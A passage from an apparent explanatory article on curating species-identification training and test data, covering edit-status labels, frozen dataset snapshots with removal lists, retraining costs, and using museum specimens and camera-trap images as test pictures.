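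| Edit status, including "unknown" | Exclude altered photographs from studies of markings |
| Export date and file hash | Establish exactly which version trained a model |

The label needs a separate "unknown" value because most photographs have no credentials. If a builder treats all of those photographs as unedited, the label will mean very little. The builder should also read any credentials before resizing the pictures.

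Older photographs can provide a fairly clean core of training data, but using only those would exclude most of the photographs of some species and regions. iNaturalist added more than 1,300 species and other groups to its classifier in May 2026 alone. A developer could train one model on older photographs and another on all of them, then compare the two on the same test set. If the second model is less accurate for a species despite having more photographs of it, someone should check the newer ones.

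Each release should be a frozen snapshot with a version number, so that others can repeat the work. A separate removal list can record each withdrawn image's number, the date and the reason. Researchers who need the old version for a comparison can still use it, and everyone else can leave those images out. The reasons matter because some AI flags are probably mistakes, as a participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* suspected. If staff later reverse a flag, they can take the photograph off the next removal list.

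A removal list is useful only if someone retrains the model. Retraining over one disputed photograph of a mallard would waste money. It would be easier to justify for a species that loses ten of its 100 examples, and the developer could switch off suggestions for that species until the model is retrained. iNaturalist already removes some species from its classifier when corrected identifications leave too few photographs.

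Human checkers should concentrate on test sets. Checking 1,000 test photographs at three minutes each would take 50 hours, while checking the 21 million training photographs from 2021 would take more than a million hours. Builders can reduce the risk further by choosing test pictures that didn't come from public uploads, such as photographs of museum specimens or images from camera traps (automatic cameras that researchers set up in the field).

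These pictures have their own limitations. A pinned moth with its wings spread looks quite different from a live one resting on bark, so a classifier may fail for reasons unrelated to generated images. Camera traps work well for deer but poorly for mosses. It is therefore better to add these pictures to the existing tests on volunteers' photographs than to replace those tests. Naturalists could also photograph live moths at their own light traps and keep some as specimens, so that anyone who doubts a test picture can examine the insect.
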